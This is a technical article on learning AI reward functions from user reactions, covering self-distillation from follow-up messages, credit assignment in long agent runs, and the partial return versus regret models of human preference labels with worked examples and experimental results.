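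Gao and colleagues also had three people edit texts without knowing which method had produced them. The editors left 60% of CIPHER's texts unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true taste. But the researchers told the editors which taste to apply, so the test doesn't show how well CIPHER handles people's own tastes, which are probably less tidy.

### Learning from follow-up messages

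In a chat, people usually reply to an answer instead of editing it, but a model can use the reply to produce the missing edit. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) includes a prompt for the model to revise its answer in light of the user's reply, while keeping to safety guidelines even if the user suggests otherwise. A developer can then treat the revision as *y′*.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a revised answer. They take the conversation so far *x*, the model's answer *y* and the user's next message *o*, and run the same model over the answer twice. The first pass gives the probability of each token as the model originally saw the conversation. For the second, they add *o* to the prompt as a message from the future. Each token *i* then gets a score:

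A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ]

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. In one of the researchers' examples, the user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only yes or no. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "water" a probability of 0.6 before seeing the complaint and 0.03 after. The score is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training discourages the extra words. The probability of "YES" should fall little or not at all. The model acts as its own teacher, and the researchers call the method *self-distillation*.

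The method depends on the model interpreting the message correctly. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, averaged over possible replies, the score for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward minus a normalising term. The proof assumes that users choose messages according to reward and that the model updates on them as an ideal statistician would. The researchers call these assumptions idealised.

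The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which yielded about 50,000 follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to general requests, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. The conversations came from a curated set, the roughly 3% of WildChat that contains signs of feedback. With a random sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard prompts. The method can therefore work even when much of the chat is irrelevant, but most of the benefit comes from messages about the answer.

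If the user changes the subject, the scores stay close to zero. In one example, the user asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, and the probabilities of the email's tokens hardly change. The method has more trouble when the user adds a new requirement. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan, the method would presumably discourage eggs for the next person who asks for pasta.

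### Disagreement about noisy feedback

Other attempts to train on complaints have gone less well. Liu and colleagues collected conversations in which users of older chatbots had objected to an answer, then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write two replacements. It wrote one from the original request alone and the other from the request, the first answer and the objection. If objections contain useful information, a model trained on the second kind of replacement should do better than one trained on the first.

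They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on about 20,000 replacements per run, drawn from either LMSYS or WildChat. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, training on answers written with the objection in view gave better results in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, and about the same result in the fourth. On WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users, it gave worse results in all four. Vicuna fell below its untrained score of 26.0, to 24.5 with LMSYS data and 23.4 with WildChat data. A cruder method, which encouraged answers that users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised, also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score.

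Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. A model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow such requests less closely. Some of the noise also came from the researchers' feedback detector. In conversations they labelled by hand, about four in ten of the messages it flagged were not feedback, and it missed nearly two-thirds of the messages that were.

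Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the scoring instead. They looked at cases where a revision written with the complaint fixed the problem and a revision written without it did not. A language-model judge comparing the two should always choose the one that fixed the problem, but on real conversations it did so in only 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions and 54% when a small one had. Improvements in style swayed the judge more easily. It also did worse on faults the large model could not fix without help, which suggests that models have trouble recognising the corrections they most need from users.

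This objection has some merit, because GPT-4 scored both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested only revision, which is easier than training a model to do better on new requests. They expect their result to hold for training but haven't tested this. Kleine Buening and colleagues found gains from training, though the gains were mostly small and language models scored several of their tests too. Their method mainly changes the parts of an answer that the complaint is relevant to, while Liu and colleagues' models imitated another model's entire answer. The same complaints may therefore help or hurt depending on how the developer uses them.

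Even a complaint that gives no details has some value. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and measured how much each of their three types of complaint raised the rate at which models fixed the errors. Explaining the fix added 9 percentage points for the large model and 32 for the small one, pointing out the problem added 6 and 17, and saying only that the answer was wrong added 3 and 10.

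### Which of sixty steps was wrong

A chat answer is a single piece of text, but an agent may take 60 steps before the user sees anything. If the user then writes that the result is wrong, the developer has one label for 60 decisions. Working out how much each decision contributed is the *credit assignment* problem. If only one step was wrong and training penalises all 60 equally, about 98% of the penalty falls on sound steps. These errors tend to cancel out over many runs, because sound steps also appear in runs that nobody complains about, but this takes a lot of data. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the problem, notes that researchers have tested their methods on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while coding agents routinely take 50 to 100 or more. It calls credit assignment "largely unsolved" when the reward is uncertain, as it is when a developer has to guess it from a complaint.

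A partial undo helps identify which actions were wrong, as when the user in the folder example restored only three files. But the agent's mistake may have come before those three moves. If it decided at step 2 that anything untouched for a month was clutter, the later moves only carried out that decision. Penalising them would teach the agent to leave those particular files alone but wouldn't correct the rule.

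A developer could ask a language model to read the record and find the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested this on failed jobs in which several agents had worked together. The model picked the right step about 3.5% to 25.5% of the time, depending on the dataset and how it read the record. Reading the whole record at once worked best for identifying the responsible agent, while reading step by step worked best for finding the faulty step. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in 60% of the harder cases but the right step in only 7%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

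High scores can be misleading too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines tasks where the fault is often an omission, meaning the agent gave up or never did something it should have. On one group of retail tasks, a rule that always blamed the last step was right 96% of the time, without reading anything. An omission has no obvious location, since the agent failed to act at every step. When the researchers told a language-model judge to count the moment of giving up as the decisive step, its accuracy rose to 85% on one group of tasks and 31% on another. They conclude that most of its error had come from a different definition of the decisive step, not from misreading the record. A user's complaint that the agent never backed up the files also doesn't settle which step should count as decisive.

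Researchers have proposed several ways to give steps separate scores. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) adds evidence from the run, such as the immediate response to each action and whether the agent keeps repeating a failed action. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses what is known after the run to revise the estimated value of each step. Kleine Buening and colleagues' token scores follow a similar idea, but they tested them on chat answers, not long runs. In principle, a developer could score the commands in the folder job the same way. The complaint that the agent should have left the drafts alone should make commands to archive drafts less likely without discouraging commands to archive old invoices. A message containing only "broken still" would give the method very little information.

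### One model for everyone or a record for each user

A developer also has to decide whom a reaction should affect. Cursor's live training of Composer updates a single model for all its users, so one person's complaint can spare others the same fault. This works well for faults that everyone dislikes, such as code that doesn't run, but less well when users' tastes conflict. Suppose 60% of users always shorten the agent's emails and 40% always lengthen them. If the training data doesn't identify the user, the logistic rule fits best when short emails score log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, higher than long ones, which is a slight preference that none of these users has.

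Gao and colleagues give three reasons for keeping a written record for each user instead. Training a separate model for each of millions of people would be expensive. Developers test a model for safety before release, and further training can invalidate the results. Users can also read and correct a written description, which nobody can do with a model's weights. However, using the record takes extra computation. On summaries, the best versions of CIPHER processed about twice as many tokens as an agent that didn't learn, and on emails about a third more. A record also helps only the user it was made for, so each new user has to report a common fault again even if someone else's record already contains the fix.

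Training on a single user's messages can work quickly, at least in simulation. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write summaries for a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly text. A judge model preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. This matched or exceeded putting the user's tastes in the prompt. When the researchers reversed the tastes after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. But Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge, so a quirk of that model could have raised the score. Fast adaptation also makes it easier for a user to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish harmful lessons from harmless ones.

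Developers could combine the two, using faults to train the shared model and keeping tastes in individual records. They would then have to sort the reactions, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did when they separated general complaints from personal ones. One user's message about the archived drafts is little evidence of which kind it is, but a company with many users could check how many others also took their drafts back out of the archive.

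## Partial return and regret as models of a human label

If a company learns that thousands of users retrieved their archived drafts, it still has to decide what each retrieval measures. Knox and colleagues proposed regret as an alternative to partial return, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls these the two mainstream preference models. The same label can have opposite meanings under the two models, and an agent that relies on partial return may learn the wrong behaviour however many labels it gets.

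### The value of a state and of an action

A reward function scores single steps, but a step that earns little may lead somewhere good. Reinforcement learning uses three further quantities to take account of this. The *state value*, V(s), is the total reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it always acts in the best way. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts in the best way after that. The *optimal advantage*, A(s, a), is the difference between the two. If *r* is the reward for the step and *s′* is the state it leads to, then

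Q(s, a) = E[ r + V(s′) ]

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) that any action offers

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

E[ ] means the probability-weighted average over everything that might happen next. The advantage is zero for the best action. For any other action it is negative, and its size is the amount of reward the agent can expect to lose by taking that action.

If every move has a reward of −1 and the goal is five moves away, the state value is −5. A move towards the goal leaves four to go, so its action value is −1 − 4 = −5 and its advantage is 0. A move in the opposite direction leaves six to go, so its action value is −1 − 6 = −7. Its advantage is −2, because the agent wastes that move and another one coming back.

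### Three scores for a segment

The three preference models differ only in how they score a segment. In the table, the sums run over all steps in the segment, "start" and "end" are its first and last states, and σ is again the logistic function.

| Model | Score of a segment | Chance that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | R = sum of r | σ(R₁ − R₂) |
| Regret | G = sum of [V(s) − Q(s, a)] | σ(G₂ − G₁) |
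| Change in expected return | D = R + V(end) − V(start) | σ(D₁ − D₂) |

Partial return ignores where the segment started and where it leads. Regret compares each action with the best one available at that moment and adds up the shortfalls, so it equals the sum of the advantages with the sign reversed. Because less regret is better, the two segments' scores swap places in the formula. Change in expected return is the reward collected during the segment plus the change in expected future return between its start and end. Knox and colleagues used this score only as a version of regret for deterministic tasks. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate model.

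*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every move again has a reward of −1 and a person compares two segments of two moves each. Only one segment consists of the best moves. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. The segment with the best moves has a regret of 0 and the other has a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that the person will choose the best moves about 98% of the time.

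Regret and change in expected return differ only in how they treat luck. Let the luck in a step be the amount by which it turned out better than the agent could expect, r + V(s′) − Q(s, a). Adding up the steps gives

change in expected return = total luck − regret

In a task without chance, every action leads to the expected state, so luck is zero and the change in expected return is the negative of regret. Knox and colleagues started from that case and then removed luck from the measure, because otherwise a good decision with a bad result could score worse than a bad decision with a good result.

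### The car and the brick wall

Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two short clips of a car speeding near a brick wall. In one, the car starts in a safe position and drives at the wall, and the clip ends just before a bad crash. In the other, the car starts out likely to crash, but the driver avoids all but a scrape. Nothing bad has happened yet in the first clip, so its partial return is zero. The scrape makes the second clip's partial return negative.

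Suppose that a scrape has a reward of −5, a crash has a reward of −100, and a safe car has a value of 0. Suppose also that the first clip ends just before an unavoidable crash, and that the scrape was the best the second driver could do. The partial return model then predicts that people will prefer the first clip more than 99% of the time, because its partial return is 0 and the second clip's is −5. The first clip's regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second clip starts from a value of −5, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The regret model therefore predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the second clip.

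Chance doesn't affect the outcomes here, so change in expected return gives the same answer as regret. Partial return gives the wrong answer because the clip ends before the crash. A longer clip would include the crash and its penalty, and all three models would then predict a preference for the scrape. Ending too early is a practical problem with agents, because users often react before the consequences of an agent's work appear.

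### A gamble with a prize of 11 or 9

Longer segments don't help when the outcome depends on chance. In another example from Knox and colleagues, an agent makes one choice and then the task ends. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives either 11 or −10, with equal probability, so its reward averages 0.5 and it is the better choice. If the higher reward is 9 instead of 11, the risky action averages −0.5, and the safe action is better.

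| Segment | Partial return, prize 11 | Regret, prize 11 | Change in expected return, prize 11 | Partial return, prize 9 | Regret, prize 9 | Change in expected return, prize 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, wins | 11 | 0 | 10.5 | 9 | 0.5 | 9 |
| Safe | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, loses | −10 | 0 | −10.5 | −10 | 0.5 | −10 |

With a prize of 11, the starting state has a value of 0.5, the value of the better action, which is to gamble. Gambling has no regret, win or lose, and playing safe has a regret of 0.5. The change in expected return is each payment minus the starting value, which gives 10.5 for a win, −0.5 for playing safe and −10.5 for a loss. With a prize of 9, the starting value is 0, gambling has a regret of 0.5 and playing safe has none.

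The best action has changed, but partial return and change in expected return both rank the segments in the same order as before: win, safe, lose. A person who labels segments by either score shows only that winning is better than playing safe and that losing is worse, which would be true for any prize above zero. Choosing between the actions requires knowing how much better and how much worse. Knox and colleagues explain this with economists' distinction between an ordinal utility function, which only ranks outcomes, and a cardinal one, which also measures how far apart they are and can therefore justify taking a risk.

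Regret labels show directly which action is better. But a person who always labels by regret rates the win and the loss as equally good, so these labels don't show that people prefer 11 to −10. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the same point about lotteries. Partial return labels show that winning is better than losing, while regret labels show that buying the ticket was a mistake, so a learner would learn more from both kinds of label than from either alone.

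### Formal regret and felt regret

Regret in these formulas is calculated from what the agent could expect at the time, so it differs from *felt regret*, the emotion of wishing one had chosen otherwise. Someone who takes the gamble with the prize of 11 and loses 10 may feel terrible, but the formal regret is zero because it was the best decision. Someone who wins 9 in the other gamble will probably be delighted, despite a formal regret of 0.5. People also normally feel regret about their own choices, while formal regret here evaluates an agent's choices using another person's rewards.

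*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the regret model to language models. It cites psychological research showing that people judge decisions by imagining what else could have happened. This research supports formal regret less than it seems to. A gambler who has just lost 10 probably compares that result with the 0 they would have got by not betting. That comparison depends on how the gamble turned out, which formal regret leaves out.

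Kim and colleagues also change the formula by assuming that the agent follows its actual policy after the action in question, rather than the best possible one. If an agent makes a backup and is then going to delete it by mistake, the backup has no regret under Knox and colleagues' formula but some under this one. This regret also differs from regret in online learning theory, which is the shortfall a learner accumulates over many repeated attempts.

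### What unlimited labels could reveal

The gamble suggests a general test for a preference model. The test assumes that a person labels every possible pair of segments of a given length, infinitely many times, exactly as the model describes. A learner then fits a reward function to these labels using the same model. Knox and colleagues call the preference model *identifiable* if, in every task and for every segment length, any reward function that fits best has the same set of optimal policies as the person's own, even if its numbers differ.

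They prove that regret passes this test. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. With unlimited labels, the reward function that fits best must reproduce the probability of every label.
2. The person chooses the segment with less regret more than half the time, so the probabilities reveal the order of all segments from least regret to most.
3. A segment has a regret of zero if every action in it is a best action, and a positive regret otherwise. The segments at the top of the order are therefore exactly the ones made up of best actions.
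4. Because the data include every segment, each best action in each state appears somewhere in this top group.
5. The fitted reward function produces the same order, so it has the same top group, the same best actions and the same optimal policies.

The proof doesn't depend on the logistic rule or on any inconsistency in the person's choices. It works because regret has a fixed minimum, zero, which identifies the best actions. The highest partial return in a task might be 50 or −2, so a partial return alone doesn't show whether the agent could have done better.

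This result concerns which labels would be most useful to have. It doesn't show that people label by regret, which is a question for experiments. It also doesn't show how well the model performs with a few hundred labels, although regret also performed better with limited data in Knox and colleagues' simulations, where each model learned from labels it had generated itself.

### Where partial return fails the test

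One failure occurs when people always choose the segment with the higher partial return. In some tasks, including the gamble, their labels then aren't enough to identify the best policy. If people make mistakes in the way the logistic rule describes, their error rate depends on the size of the prize. They would choose the safe result over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons with a prize of 11, and about once in 8,100 with a prize of 9. But if people also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they would make this choice about 5% of the time with either prize, and the difference would be nearly impossible to detect. Knox and colleagues consider it a weakness for an algorithm to depend on people making exactly the right sort of error.

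Consistent labels can also fail in tasks with no randomness. Suppose an agent can finish a job directly, with a penalty of 10, or by a two-step detour. If each step of the detour has a penalty of 4, the detour is better, with a total penalty of 8. If each has a penalty of 6, the direct route is better. A person who compares single steps by partial return will rank either step of the detour above the direct route in both cases, because 4 and 6 are both less than 10. Comparing two-step segments would solve the problem here, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar task for any fixed segment length. With regret, the labels change when the best route does, because the direct route has a regret of 2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

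Partial return also fails in tasks of variable length, where the agent's actions affect how soon it reaches the end, however consistent people are. Adding a constant *c* to the reward for every step raises the partial returns of two *n*-step segments by *c* × *n* each, which leaves the predicted labels unchanged. But it can completely change the best policy. An agent that gets −1 for every step will hurry to the goal, while one that gets +1 will avoid the goal for as long as it can. Labels that follow partial return fit both reward functions equally well. The constant makes no difference to the best policy when every run from a given state has the same length, or when the task never ends. Regret avoids the problem because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the regrets.

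The last failure involves discounting. So far a later reward has counted as much as an immediate one, but many tasks have a *discount factor*, δ, between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts for only δ^t of its full amount. Suppose an agent can take 5 now, or take nothing now and 8 on the next step. Waiting is worth 7.2 if δ is 0.9, which makes it the better choice, but only 4 if δ is 0.5. If each segment has just one step, its partial return is the immediate reward, which doesn't depend on δ. The labels then rank 8 above 5 and 5 above 0 whatever δ is, so a learner that doesn't already know δ can't find the best policy. Regret depends on the value of the next state, and therefore on δ, even for a single step.

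One-step segments are common in practice because developers of chat models usually treat a whole response as a single action. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that developers then train the model as if each conversation ended with the model's next reply, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. They find no justification for this in multi-turn chat, although the resulting models are very capable.

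### Treating advantage as reward

If people's labels really follow regret, that success needs an explanation, and Knox and colleagues offer one. Both models add up a number for each step and put the difference between the totals through the logistic function. So if people label by regret but the developer assumes partial return, the algorithm will learn the optimal advantage of each action, and the developer will mistake it for the reward.

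If the estimate is exact, the mistake doesn't harm the agent's behaviour. The best action in every state has a "reward" of zero, and every other action has a negative "reward". No policy can total more than zero, and the agent gets zero by always taking the best action. The discount factor also stops mattering, because the agent never gains anything by waiting.

Errors in an inexact estimate can add up. If the learned advantages around a loop that returns the agent to its starting state sum to slightly more than zero, an agent that maximises their sum will circle forever. If every loop sums to less than zero, the agent will end the task when it can, even if it should keep going. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents that maximised this sum with agents that simply took the action with the highest learned advantage. Performance differed in 75 of the runs, and in 73 of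 those the loop sums correctly predicted which agent would do better. Adding imaginary steps with zero reward after the end of each task moved the estimates closer to their correct values but did not remove the problem.

An advantage is also valid only for the environment in which people gave the labels. It shows that an action was a mistake there, but not why. A reward function should carry over better when the environment changes, because the agent can use it to work out the best action again.

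### When the models agree

In a task without chance, regret and change in expected return always make the same predictions. Partial return also makes these predictions if the two segments start in the same state and both run until the task ends. The starting values then cancel out and the end values are zero, which leaves only the rewards along the way. If the task involves chance but the other two conditions hold, change in expected return still agrees with partial return, and only regret differs. This is why the gap between winning and playing safe in the gamble is 11 by both partial return and change in expected return.

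Developers can avoid part of the choice between partial return and regret by asking people to compare complete runs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole runs to avoid assuming partial return for segments, even though this makes it harder to work out which step earned the label.

A user's reaction usually concerns a complete job too, but the user keeps working in the folder after the agent finishes. Much of what they care about depends on what they find there later. The end state therefore has value for them, so the partial return and regret models can give different results even for a finished job.

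### What the regret model assumes

Like partial return, the regret model assumes that people choose according to the logistic rule or something close to it. It also makes a more demanding assumption, that people can tell a best action from a worse one. Knox and colleagues admit that this is less true where people have less expertise. This is a serious problem for AI agents, because people often delegate work they couldn't do well themselves. A programmer may see that a new function runs but not realize that a much simpler design was possible. The function has positive regret in the formula, but the programmer will label it as if it had none.

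Regret also describes a person's labels well only if that person values a good decision above a lucky one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either decisions or results, depending on their training and how they are asked. If people judge by results, change in expected return seems to describe their labels better, because it includes the effect of luck and still accounts for where the segment begins and ends.

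Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that the regret model also requires people to have correct beliefs about how the world works. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares a one-step path to the left edge of a grid with a two-step path. The person prefers the path to the edge because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. If the learner's model correctly treats the edge as a dead end and assumes that the person knows this, the learner can explain the choice only by wrongly inferring a large reward at the edge.

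They propose *bootstrapped return* instead, the partial return plus the person's own estimate of what will follow from the end state. The estimate may be wrong, and the learner fits it alongside the reward function. In the example, the left edge gets a high estimate but no reward. Similarly, in chess, a learner could infer that a person who keeps choosing games in which the opponent loses a queen cares only about winning.

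Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two axioms: that some reward function expresses the person's preferences about whole futures, and that the person compares segments by imagining, in a consistent way, how each would continue. Any reward function that, together with an estimate of what follows, fits the person's choices between segments will then also express their preferences about whole futures. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same score to model people's choices. *SP3O* also proposes a compromise, a model that takes account of the future but is meant to need fewer assumptions than regret.

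Marklund and Van Roy's objection matters for agents because users may be wrong about what an agent has done. Suppose the user in the folder example wrongly believes that the archive deletes its contents after 30 days, and so takes the drafts out. A learner that knows the archive is permanent and uses the regret model will conclude that the user dislikes having drafts there. Bootstrapped return at least allows for the possibility that the user is mistaken about the archive. But the learner can infer only the sum of the reward and the estimate from a single retrieval, so it would need to see many different comparisons, or ask the user, to separate the two.

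The regret model is also harder to compute. State values depend on the reward function, so the learner should in principle recompute the best policy whenever it revises its estimate of the rewards. Knox and colleagues avoid this by approximating the values from a set of policies prepared in advance, but they acknowledge that a suitable set may be hard to produce for complex tasks.

### An illustration: the folder and the failed update

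All three models describe a person comparing two segments, so applying them to users' reactions takes some extra reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, the user in the folder example immediately gains 1 point for every file the agent clears away. Three of the 12 files are drafts, and the user will lose 6 points for each archived draft later, when they need it and have to fetch it. The agent's best option was to archive only the other nine files, for a total of 9 points.

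The agent's run has a partial return of 12, because all the penalties come later. The partial return model therefore predicts that the user will prefer it to the nine-file run about 95% of the time. Regret includes the later penalties. Moving a draft earns 1 and leads to a penalty of 6, while leaving it alone earns nothing, so each of the three moves has a regret of 5 and the whole run has a regret of 15. The change in expected return is 12 − 18 − 9 = −15, which is the negative of the regret because the agent knew exactly where every file would end up.

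When the user takes the drafts back out of the archive, a learner that assumes partial return can fit this correction by giving archiving a draft a negative reward, perhaps −5. The true rewards are 1 now and −6 later, so the learner has again treated the advantage as the reward. The agent will now leave drafts alone, as the user wants. But if a new search tool makes archived drafts easy to find, the later −6 disappears and the user would be happy to have drafts archived, while the learned reward stays at −5.

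The agent could have a regret of 15 without having been careless. The user had never mentioned drafts, and the agent may have made the most sensible choice given what it knew. The formula measures its decisions against the user's actual reward function, whether or not the agent could have known it. Regret therefore includes losses from not knowing what the user wants, though it leaves out losses from bad luck.

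For an example of bad luck, suppose instead that an agent can leave a program as it is, which is worth 0, or install an update that is equally likely to speed the program up, worth 11, or to break it, worth −10. As in the gamble, installing the update is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better decision. The agent installs it, the program breaks, and the user undoes the change.

Suppose the undo is a choice between the agent's action and doing nothing, ignoring the effort it takes. Partial return is −10 for the update and 0 for doing nothing, so the user is almost certain to undo the update. Change in expected return gives −10.5 and −0.5, which leads to the same prediction. Regret is 0 for installing the update and 0.5 for doing nothing, so the regret model predicts that the user will undo it only about 38% of the time. It predicts the same 38% when the update works, even though hardly anyone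 would undo an update that made their program faster.

An undo compares two states, so it probably tracks outcomes more closely than decisions. A user can think that the agent was right to try the update and still undo it, because going back is now the best option. In this example, users would undo about half of all updates, and they would undo just as many if a successful update were worth 9 and installing it were a mistake. A developer who read the undos as regret labels would conclude in both cases that the two actions were equally good. To find out which action is better, the developer would have to record how often updates fail and learn from some other source how much users gain from a successful update.

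Edits have a similar limitation, since they compare one version of a text with another. A complaint about the agent's decision can provide more information. A user who writes "You should have run the tests first" is identifying a better action the agent could have taken, and could write this even after an update that happened to work.

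## Which model people's judgements follow

The regret model's mathematical advantages matter only if people label roughly as it assumes. Knox and colleagues tested this by teaching people a reward function and asking them to compare segments. The regret model predicted their choices better than the other model did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later found that which model predicts better also depends on how researchers train people and what they ask them.

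### The delivery task

The participants judged how a delivery van drove on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the trip. Each move costs $1 on white road and $2 on brick. Some squares have a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. The coins stay in place, so at best they cancel the cost of driving on white road. Knox and colleagues designed the task so that people could easily spot bad driving but would usually struggle to find the best route. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise the best action.

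Participants learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, typically three moves long, and could answer left, right, "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

The models can make opposite predictions. Suppose a van on white road has a coin on the square behind it and the destination several squares ahead. In one segment, the van backs onto the coin, returns, and backs onto it again, for a total of −1. In the other, it drives three squares towards the destination, for a total of −3. Partial return predicts that 88% of people will prefer the van that keeps returning to the coin. That van has a regret of 2, because it has spent $1 and is now one square further from its destination. The other van has no regret, so the regret model predicts that 88% will prefer the van that makes progress.

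Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They removed 58 who scored poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 labels. Removing nearly two-thirds of the participants is drastic, but the sheep rule shouldn't favour either model, since hitting a sheep is much worse than avoiding it under both.

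The table shows the average logarithmic penalty for each model's predictions, calculated as in reward learning. The last column converts this average back into a probability. For example, a model that always assigned a 56% probability to the person's choice would have an average penalty of about 0.57.

| Model | Average penalty | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
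| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Partial return, start value and end value, with fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts the labels better than partial return, but neither predicts them very well. Some of the penalty is unavoidable, because no model of this kind can have a penalty below 0.693 on a pair labelled "same". The researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap between their penalties would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pairs. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not change any of the penalties.

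The fitted weights in the last row are more informative about how people judged. Partial return gives no weight to the value of the start and end states, while regret gives both as much weight as the rewards in between. The participants gave the end state 94% as much weight as those rewards and the start state 53%. So they looked ahead almost as much as the regret model assumes, but made only about half as much allowance for a van that started in a bad position. This shortfall may matter less for users' reactions, because when a user compares an agent's result with an edited or restored version, both began from the same state and the start value cancels out.

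### What an agent learned from the labels

Knox and colleagues then gave a learning algorithm the labels but not the dollar amounts. They divided the data into training sets of different sizes, fitted a reward function to each set, and used the true rewards to score the best policy for that function. Random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1, and they called anything above 0.9 near-optimal.

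With about 180 labels or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret model almost always scored slightly higher. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. In this task, the regret model could therefore have helped a developer with only a few dozen labels a good deal, while adding little for one with plenty.

Partial return did this well only because the researchers collected extra data to help it. In the first round, the two segments in a pair always contained the same number of moves that didn't end the trip, so the labels couldn't show whether an additional move was good or bad. This is partial return's unknown-constant problem. Agents trained on the first round's data with partial return always did worse than random driving, while those trained with regret were always near-optimal. Knox and colleagues then added pairs in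 which one trip ended earlier than the other or only one trip ended. A developer working from a log of users' reactions may not be able to add the missing comparisons so easily.

### Changing how people label

Since no simple model fits people perfectly, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the model. They used the delivery task again and compared three interventions with control groups:

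- **Showing the numbers.** Participants saw each segment's partial return or regret while they compared the pair, but nobody told them to use it.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the scores, practised choosing by it and received feedback. They then labelled new pairs without seeing the scores.
- **Changing the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret.

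The researchers also repeated the training experiment with a new task for the final labels. Participants still learned the scoring method on the delivery map, but then judged a spaceship travelling to Earth, with different rewards. The table gives the percentage of labels that agreed with the model the researchers were trying to encourage.

| Intervention | Model encouraged | People (treated, control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, treated | Significant? |
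|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes |
| Training, new task | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes |
| Training, new task | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No |
| Question only | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Yes |
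| Question only | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | No |

In all four control groups, the labels agreed with regret more often than with partial return. This supports the earlier result with new participants. But people moved towards partial return whenever the researchers encouraged it, even when the only change was the wording of a question.

Showing people the scores had large effects, but it isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate the scores would already know the reward function. The comparison with the control group is also imperfect, because the groups judged different pairs. The control group saw far fewer pairs in which a trip ended early, so part of the difference may come from the pairs themselves. In the training and question experiments, the groups being compared labelled the same pairs.

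Training also required a different question. People trained in partial return had to choose the path with the highest "score so far", and those trained in regret the path with the highest "biggest possible final score", so their answers are closer to arithmetic than to preference. People can evidently apply a rule that they don't think is right. When asked how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, the partial return group averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), and the regret group averaged 6.3.

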